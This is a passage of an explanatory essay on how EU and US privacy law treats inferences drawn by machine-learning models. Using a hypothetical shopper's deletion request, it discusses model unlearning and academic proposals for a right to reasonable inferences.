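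These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest. EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports the Council's approval of the changes, the last step before they became law in July. According to ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation*, the amended Act delays some requirements, reduces the burden on smaller organisations and adds restrictions on sexual deepfakes.

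### The unfinished Digital Omnibus

The changes to the AI Act were one half of the Digital Omnibus, a package that the Commission proposed in November 2025. The other half would amend the GDPR and the rules on cookies. The member states agreed on their position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026)). Negotiations can begin only when the European Parliament also has a position. Cornelißen expects that in February 2027 (*Daten-Omnibus* (2026)). The existing rules apply in the meantime.

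The most important dispute for person-level models is over the definition of personal data. Under the Commission's proposal, data would not necessarily count as personal just because someone could use them to identify an individual. A company that bought the record "customer 48113: (0.9, 0.2)" might then have argued that the law didn't apply to it, because only the seller knew who the customer was. White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that the member states rejected this change and kept the current definition. The EU's data protection authorities had also opposed the change.

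The member states did accept another of the Commission's ideas. As Cornelißen explains, a new article would confirm that companies may process personal data to develop and run AI on the basis of "legitimate interest", without asking for consent. Many companies already rely on this basis, but its legality is disputed. The wording covers AI systems in general, so it could help a shop with a purchase model as well as a chatbot maker. Critics such as Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, think the member states have agreed to more data use and less privacy.

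### American rules, from disclosure to destroyed models

California's privacy law explicitly counts inferences as personal information if a business uses them to build a profile of someone's preferences, behaviour, intelligence or similar characteristics. In 2022, the state's attorney general concluded that people may demand to see the inferences a business has itself made about them, but not the algorithm behind them. The narrower right to deletion covers only information the business collected *from* the person, so a score the sports shop calculated about Nadia arguably falls outside it.

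California's Delete Act covers data brokers, most of which are unknown to the people whose data they hold. A California resident can submit one deletion request on a state website, and every registered broker must check for new requests at least every 45 days and delete that person's data. The rules also cover inferences drawn from data the broker obtained from others. They don't cover data a company collects from its own customers, or some records that other laws regulate, such as credit reports.

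From 1 January 2027, Californian businesses that use automated technology for significant decisions must tell people beforehand, let them opt out in many cases and explain the result on request. Significant decisions include those on loans, housing, education, jobs and healthcare. The rules don't cover advertising or systems that only help a person who really makes the decision. They would cover a model that rejects loan applications, but not the model that chooses Nadia's advertisements.

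The FTC has sometimes gone further and ordered companies to destroy models. Its 2019 order after the Cambridge Analytica scandal covered both Facebook users' data and the algorithms derived from it. In 2021, the FTC made the photo app Everalbum delete face recognition models developed with users' photographs. In 2022, it made the company formerly known as Weight Watchers delete algorithms built on data that its app had collected from children without their parents' permission. These orders remove the benefit of breaking the law, which a fine may not do. But each order applies only to one company that the FTC had accused of a violation, and none gives Nadia the right to have a model deleted.

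In New York, a shop that uses personal data to set someone's price must display the sentence "This price was set by an algorithm using your personal data." Retailers challenged this as forced speech, but a federal judge dismissed their case in October 2025. The law doesn't forbid individual prices, and a shopper who sees the notice can't tell whether the price is higher or lower than other people's. California's restrictions on pricing algorithms, which took effect in January 2026, are aimed at competitors that use a common algorithm to coordinate prices, whether or not the algorithm uses personal data.

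### One deletion request, step by step

Suppose Nadia lives in Germany and has grounds under the GDPR to ask the sports shop to delete everything it has about her. By the time she asks, the shop has trained its purchase model on her records and used that model's predictions to train a smaller model for its app. It has also put her on a seed list for a social network's lookalike audience, and another team has saved her score to decide who may pay in instalments.

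| Where her data went | What should happen | What may survive |
|---|---|---|
| The shop's event log | The shop deletes her five records | The invoice for the gels, which tax law requires it to keep |
| Features, embedding and score | The shop deletes them | Copies in old backups, for a time |
| The instalment team's file | The shop deletes her score | The score, if the privacy team doesn't know about the file |
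| The seed list | The shop tells the social network to remove her | The network's own records of her |
| The lookalike audience | Usually nothing | Strangers selected because they resemble people like her |
| The purchase model | Usually nothing | The slight effect of her records on its parameters |
| The smaller model in the app | Usually nothing | The part of that effect it learned from the larger model |

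Nadia's data have only a tiny remaining effect on the purchase model. Suppose the training data held 1,000 customers with the same features, including Nadia, and 400 of them bought the shoe but she did not. The model would learn a purchase probability of 40.00%. If engineers removed her data and retrained the model, it would learn 400/999, or 40.04%.

Engineers can remove Nadia's influence completely without repeating all the training. In a method called SISA, published in 2021, they divide the training data into, say, 20 parts, train a model on each and combine the predictions. When Nadia leaves, they retrain only the model whose part contained her records. The combined predictions are often less accurate, because each model learns from less data. The smaller model in the app would need retraining too, and Meta would have to consider retraining hundreds of models.

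The law does not clearly require any of this. In December 2024, the European data protection authorities said that a model trained on personal data isn't automatically anonymous, and that regulators can order a company to delete a model it developed unlawfully. Whether a model still contains personal data depends on how likely it is that someone could extract that data. Nobody could realistically recover Nadia's five records from the parameters of a logistic regression, whereas a large language model may have memorised whole sentences.

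Even perfect deletion of Nadia's data wouldn't prevent the shop from making the same prediction again. If she returns a month later with a new account, looks at the shoe twice and buys some gels much as before, the model will again put her chance of buying at about 0.40. It can do this without her old records because it learned from what 999 other people did, and she has no right to have their data deleted.

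### Should the law regulate inferences?

In *A Right to Reasonable Inferences* (2019), the legal scholars Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt argue that European law protects the data people provide much better than the conclusions companies draw from them. They call inferences "economy class" personal data. A person can correct a wrong date of birth, but has little chance of disproving a prediction that she will default on a loan next year.

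Their proposed right would apply to *high-risk inferences*, which invade privacy, damage someone's reputation, or are hard to verify but used for important decisions. Before drawing one, a company would have to explain why the data are an acceptable basis for it, why the inference is relevant to the purpose, and whether the data and method are reliable. The person could challenge the inference afterwards.

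The shop with the pregnancy model, for example, would have to justify examining women's purchases for signs of pregnancy, explain why it needs to know, and disclose that only 14% of the women it flags are pregnant. It might persuade a regulator that this is accurate enough for posting a catalogue, but hardly that the same flag should affect an application for credit.

Nadia's deletion request illustrates a problem that the philosopher Rainer Mühlhoff describes in his work on "predictive privacy" (2021 and 2023). He argues that when some people share their data, companies can predict sensitive facts about everyone else. One person's consent therefore affects other people, and a right that each person exercises alone can't solve the problem. Anonymising the training data doesn't help either, because a model can learn the pattern without names.

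Mühlhoff and the lawyer Hannah Ruschemeier propose extending *purpose limitation* to trained models. Under European law, a company that collects data for one purpose can't freely use them for another, but this rule is much weaker once the data have been used to train a model that doesn't count as personal data. Suppose researchers train a model to detect depression from speech, using recordings from patients who agreed to help medicine. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier would let regulators stop an employer from using that model on job applicants. Wachter and Mittelstadt's right would help an applicant only after the employer used the model on her, or shortly before.

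The most common objection to new duties to justify inferences is cost. The Commission presented the Digital Omnibus as a way to save businesses 5 billion euros by 2029 (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining Digital Omnibus*), and these duties would add costs at the same time. They could also favour large companies. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg found that websites used 15% fewer outside technology suppliers just after the GDPR took effect in 2018, and that the market became more concentrated, with Google gaining relative to its competitors. Purpose limitation would be especially expensive for companies that use one encoder for many tasks, because each new use would need its own justification.

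The rules could also prevent useful predictions. A strict rule could stop a lender from using details such as the type of device to assess customers without a credit score, as Berg and colleagues did, so the lender might have to reject those customers or charge them more. To detect fraud, banks need to infer things that their customers would rather they didn't. A company that can't estimate its customers' ethnicity may be unable to check whether its model discriminates.

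Wachter and Mittelstadt propose a rule limited to high-risk inferences, and these objections are weaker against it than against a rule that covers every inference. The estimated saving of 5 billion euros is for a package of changes, including those to cookies and incident reports, so it gives little idea of what their rule would cost. Many lenders already test their models, and their main new expense would be documenting the results. Employers and lenders that have never checked their predictions would pay more, but errors in those predictions already harm their applicants.

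Enforcement would be difficult in either case, because an embedding can encode a sensitive trait without a label for it. A regulator could test whether an embedding predicts such traits, but many useful embeddings will predict some of them slightly better than chance. The law would need to set a threshold or focus on how companies use embeddings. Under the second approach, a company could keep Nadia's embedding, but a lender that used it to refuse her a loan would have to show that it predicts repayment.
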